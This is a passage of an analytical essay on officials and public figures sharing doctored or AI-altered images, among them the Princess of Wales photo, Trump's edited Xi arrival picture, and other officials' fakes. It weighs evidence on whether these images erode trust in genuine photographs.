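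The Acosta clip and the doctored Women's March photo that the National Archives exhibited come close to refuting Don Moynihan's claim that the altered photo of Levy Armstrong took the country into "new territory". (Pelosi's picture came from Congress.) But neither the clip nor the Women's March photo contained an invented detail as specific as tears, and neither contradicts Moynihan's narrower statement that he had never seen an American government use AI this way.

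### The Princess of Wales's family photo

On 10 March 2024, Mother's Day in Britain, Kensington Palace released a photo of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was the first official picture of her since she had surgery, and rumours about her health were already spreading. The Associated Press, Reuters, Getty and AFP all withdrew it the same day. The Associated Press had noticed that Princess Charlotte's left hand didn't line up, PBS reported, although nobody suggested that the whole photo was fake.

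An agency withdraws a picture by sending its clients a "kill notice", which tells them to stop using it. AFP's notice asked clients to remove the photo immediately from all their online services. According to Press Gazette, the Associated Press's editing rules forbid digitally blurring a background and even removing red eye.

The princess apologised for editing the photo. Royal sources described her changes as "minor adjustments", but the palace refused to release the original. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, told the BBC that the big agencies had all asked for it and received no reply, NZ Herald reported. AFP had worked with the palace for many years but stopped treating it as a trusted source. "When you're let down by a source, the bar is raised," Chetwynd said. AFP's previous photo withdrawals had involved the state news agencies of North Korea and Iran, he said in Mediaite's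 *Kensington Palace No Longer ‘Trusted Source’ At AFP*.

Of the earlier cases, this is the best evidence that one doctored picture can damage trust in an institution, because a person responsible for the decision publicly gave the reason. But the palace's silence about the original also contributed to the loss of trust, and AFP became more suspicious of one source, not of photographs in general. News agencies check pictures professionally, so their reaction is a poor guide to the public's.

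No major agency is known to have announced the same step against the White House after January 2026, possibly because the agencies had sent the palace's photo to their clients as news and were therefore responsible for it. The White House posted its picture of Levy Armstrong directly on X, so it reached the public without going through an editor. Sachs had complained about this use of social media in 2013, and a kill notice can do little about photos published this way.

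### What the White House posted later in 2026

The Society of Professional Journalists asked the White House to take down the altered photo. The White House is not known to have corrected it or apologised for it, and it is unclear whether the post is still up.

Trump and his staff have deleted other posts. In the first week of February, Trump's account posted a racist video showing Barack and Michelle Obama as primates. It was deleted after civil rights leaders and Republican senators criticised it, according to CP24 (2026). Trump refused to apologise, and the White House blamed a staff member. In April he also deleted the image of himself as Jesus. In both cases people on his own side had objected, whereas most of the public criticism of the altered photo came from journalists, lawyers and political opponents.

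Boak (2026), in *Trump posts AI superhero memes*, described an "extraordinarily heavy torrent" of more joking images from Trump and the White House over the Labor Day weekend in September. One video gave Trump the ring of the comic-book hero Green Lantern, which he used to build a border wall and a row of factories. Another post showed him in a hockey uniform, looming over the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney. Kaelan Dorr repeated his January reply, "The memes will continue", and added, "The winning will continue."

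Nobody would mistake these posts for records of real events, so the word "meme" does fit them. They suggest that realistic fakes of news events did not become the White House's usual style after January.

Trump has also posted altered images on his own account. In May he was the source of an image altered to show Joe Biden turned away from Xi Jinping, the president of China, according to Media Bias Fact Check's *Does an image show Joe Biden turned away from Xi Jinping?* (2026). In July he posted a doctored photo of the Obamas and Air Force One with graffiti on the plane, CP24 reported. Most people would guess that nobody had spray-painted the presidential plane. The Biden image is more like the altered photo of Levy Armstrong, because a leader might well turn away from another at a summit, and few viewers could remember whether it had happened.

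### Trump's picture with Xi Jinping

Xi arrived at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland on 23 September 2026 for a state visit. Trump met him on the tarmac, and press photographers caught Trump grimacing as an American B-1 bomber flew over the two men. The next day, Trump posted a picture of the scene on Truth Social in which he salutes with a composed face. The words "Only Trump" appear across the picture.

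AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* reported that someone appeared to have altered the unflattering grimace. Live footage shows Trump wearing both gloves during the salute, but his left hand is bare in the posted picture, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Makes Baffling Edit to His Big Moment*. Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, an article for the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that the plane, Xi's appearance and parts of the background had also changed. Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol, was standing behind Trump, and her face and clothes look different in his version.

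Crowley's altered face misled at least one newspaper. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* said that the woman appeared to be Natalie Harp, a close aide to Trump, and its headline named Harp without qualification. The paper already knew that the picture was probably AI-generated but still used it to identify who had been there.

Reports also disagree about whether Trump's photo was edited to remove Melania Trump and Xi's wife, Peng Liyuan, who had walked behind their husbands on the red carpet. IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Weird' AI-Style Photo Edits Out Melania* (2026) says it was. The Daily Beast thought Trump had chosen one of the few photos in which neither woman was visible. Finding the exact original would settle this, but AFP could say only that its own photo and those of other agencies seemed to match.

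*Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA* (Artuch, 2026), a fact check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, concluded that the picture had been manipulated with AI. IBTimes UK, however, pointed out that no forensic analysis had established the method. The number of needless changes makes AI more likely, as the missing lipstick did in January. If AI was used, the change to Crowley's face was probably unintentional.

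It is not known who made the picture. Boak reported that Trump sometimes takes memes from his online supporters and that government staff sometimes make them, so either could be the source. The Jerusalem Post wrote that neither Trump nor the White House had commented by 25 September. But Trump had stood on that tarmac a day earlier, so he was better placed than almost anyone to see that the picture was wrong.

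The Xi picture is some evidence on whether the administration also alters photos of the president to make him look healthier, a question EFF raised. Trump is 80, and his bruised hands and apparent naps in meetings have prompted many questions online about his health. He then posted a version of a public event in which he no longer flinched. That doesn't prove that the purpose was to hide frailty, or that anyone on his staff was involved.

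The picture fits the meme defence even less well than the altered arrest photo did, since it contains no recognisable joke. It did less harm, because it flattered the president and did not humiliate a woman under arrest. It was also much easier to expose, because several agencies had photographers on the tarmac. The Daily Beast published its article on the morning of the day Trump posted the picture.

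### Whether other officials copied the White House

Ramesh Srinivasan predicted that the White House's example would give other powerful people permission to share synthetic content without a label. Trump's later posts don't show whether he was right, because Trump was posting AI content long before January. Evidence for the prediction would have to come from other officials or agencies that started sharing such content afterwards.

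James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review at the end of January that the Department of Homeland Security was using AI video generators from Google and Adobe to make and edit material for the public. He found this in the department's inventory of the commercial AI tools it used. The inventory came out only days after the White House post, so the department had almost certainly started using the generators before then. The inventory doesn't show which of the department's videos came from these tools or whether any of them misled people, and an agency can also use a video generator for harmless animations.

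Counts of AI posts also suggest an earlier start. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reviewed the AI content on Trump's Truth Social account up to October 2025 and found a surge that began in May. Many of the posts from September and October were about his opponents and the government shutdown. The most widely shared was a deepfake video of Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, set to mariachi music. The review didn't cover the White House's account, so we can't tell from it whether the White House posted more AI content after January. AFP's first report on the altered photo already described it as an example of the administration's increasing use of such imagery.

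The administration's opponents shared altered pictures too. A version of the Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026) called the White House's picture part of "a deluge of AI-edited imagery" that people across the political spectrum were sharing after federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Less than a week after the White House post, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, showed an AI-altered picture of Pretti's shooting on the Senate floor. The cable channel MS NOW broadcast an AI-altered portrait of Pretti.

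Durbin is the sort of official Srinivasan had in mind, but his office's response counts slightly against the prediction. The office said staff had not realised the picture was edited, and it expressed regret. An official who felt the White House had given everyone permission might have defended the picture or pointed to the White House's example.

Occupy Democrats, a left-wing political group with a large Facebook page, posted a later fake on 1 July 2026. The photo seemed to show an army officer carrying the "nuclear football", the briefcase a president would use to order a nuclear strike, chained to what the post called a "diaper bag" held by Natalie Harp. Malashenko (2026), in *ALTERED Photo Shows Army Officer With 'Nuclear Football' Chained To 'Diaper Bag'*, found that AI had added both the officer and the briefcase. The group holds no public office and was mocking Trump, so the post is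 weak evidence that officials feel freer to mislead.

American politicians outside the White House had shared doctored photos before. In 2023 Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman from Florida, posted a fake picture of Trump playing golf. According to PolitiFact, it was a photo of the professional golfer John Daly with Trump's face added, and fact-checkers had exposed it in 2017 and again in 2021. Moskowitz's staff did not answer PolitiFact's questions.

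The evidence so far doesn't confirm Srinivasan's prediction. Altered pictures are common among officials and their critics, but both groups used them before the White House altered the photo of Levy Armstrong, and none of these people is known to have cited the White House as a precedent. Cheap and convenient editing tools would explain most of this use. The White House's example may still have made some officials less embarrassed about using such tools, but that would be hard to detect from outside.

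### Genuine pictures that people doubted

Hany Farid predicted that doctored pictures would make people doubt real ones from the same source. The closest match is again the case of the Princess of Wales. On 22 March 2024, twelve days after the family photo, she announced in a video that she had cancer. BBC Studios had filmed the video, yet some people on social media insisted it was AI-generated. Rumours about her health had started before the family photo, so some of these people would probably have rejected any picture of her. But the palace had just released a doctored photo and refused to show the original, which gave them a much better argument.

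An altered copy can also discredit the original. In August 2024, a post on X claimed that AI had made the photo of Trump raising his fist after a gunman shot at him in Butler, Pennsylvania. O'Rourke (2024) explained in *No, this isn’t an AI-generated photo of Trump raising his fist* that the real photo, taken by an Associated Press photographer, doesn't show Trump with six fingers, but an altered version does. Something similar could happen to Noem's photo. Someone who finds both pictures of Levy Armstrong years from now, without the news reports, might guess wrongly which is real.

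Suspicion can also lead people to blame the wrong source. In 2020 a Twitter user crudely enlarged the crowd in a photo of Trump's arrival in Tampa, thinking the joke was obvious. A Facebook user then claimed that the White House had released the image (Kertscher, 2020, *No, White House didn’t release a doctored image of Trump’s airport crowd*). Any unpopular government will face some such false accusations, but after January 2026 the White House is in a worse position to deny them.

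None of these doubts resulted from the altered photo of Levy Armstrong. Journalists' hesitation over the photo of Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs also came before it. There is still no well-documented case in which people rejected a genuine official photo and gave the altered photo as their reason.

### Cause and coincidence

That gap is weaker evidence against Farid's view than it may seem, because people rarely explain why they disbelieve a picture. AFP's decision about Kensington Palace is unusual because a spokesman gave the reason. A reader who scrolls past a genuine government photo, thinking it is probably fake, leaves no record of that doubt and might not remember which earlier fake prompted it.

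Comparing the periods before and after the altered photo doesn't help much, because fakes were already increasing with better editing tools and Trump's own AI posts. Isolating the photo's effect would require regularly measuring how readily people believed genuine photos from many governments, some that had been caught doctoring pictures and some that hadn't.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Critics exposed Pelosi's photo, the Acosta clip, the Armstrong photo and the Xi picture by comparing them with other pictures or footage of the same events. Editors spotted the changes to the Princess of Wales's photo without an original, but only because the editing around a child's hand was clumsy. A skilful alteration to a photo of an event that nobody else recorded would probably not be on the list. These cases can't show how often officials doctor pictures, and they make exposure look quicker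 and more certain than it may be.
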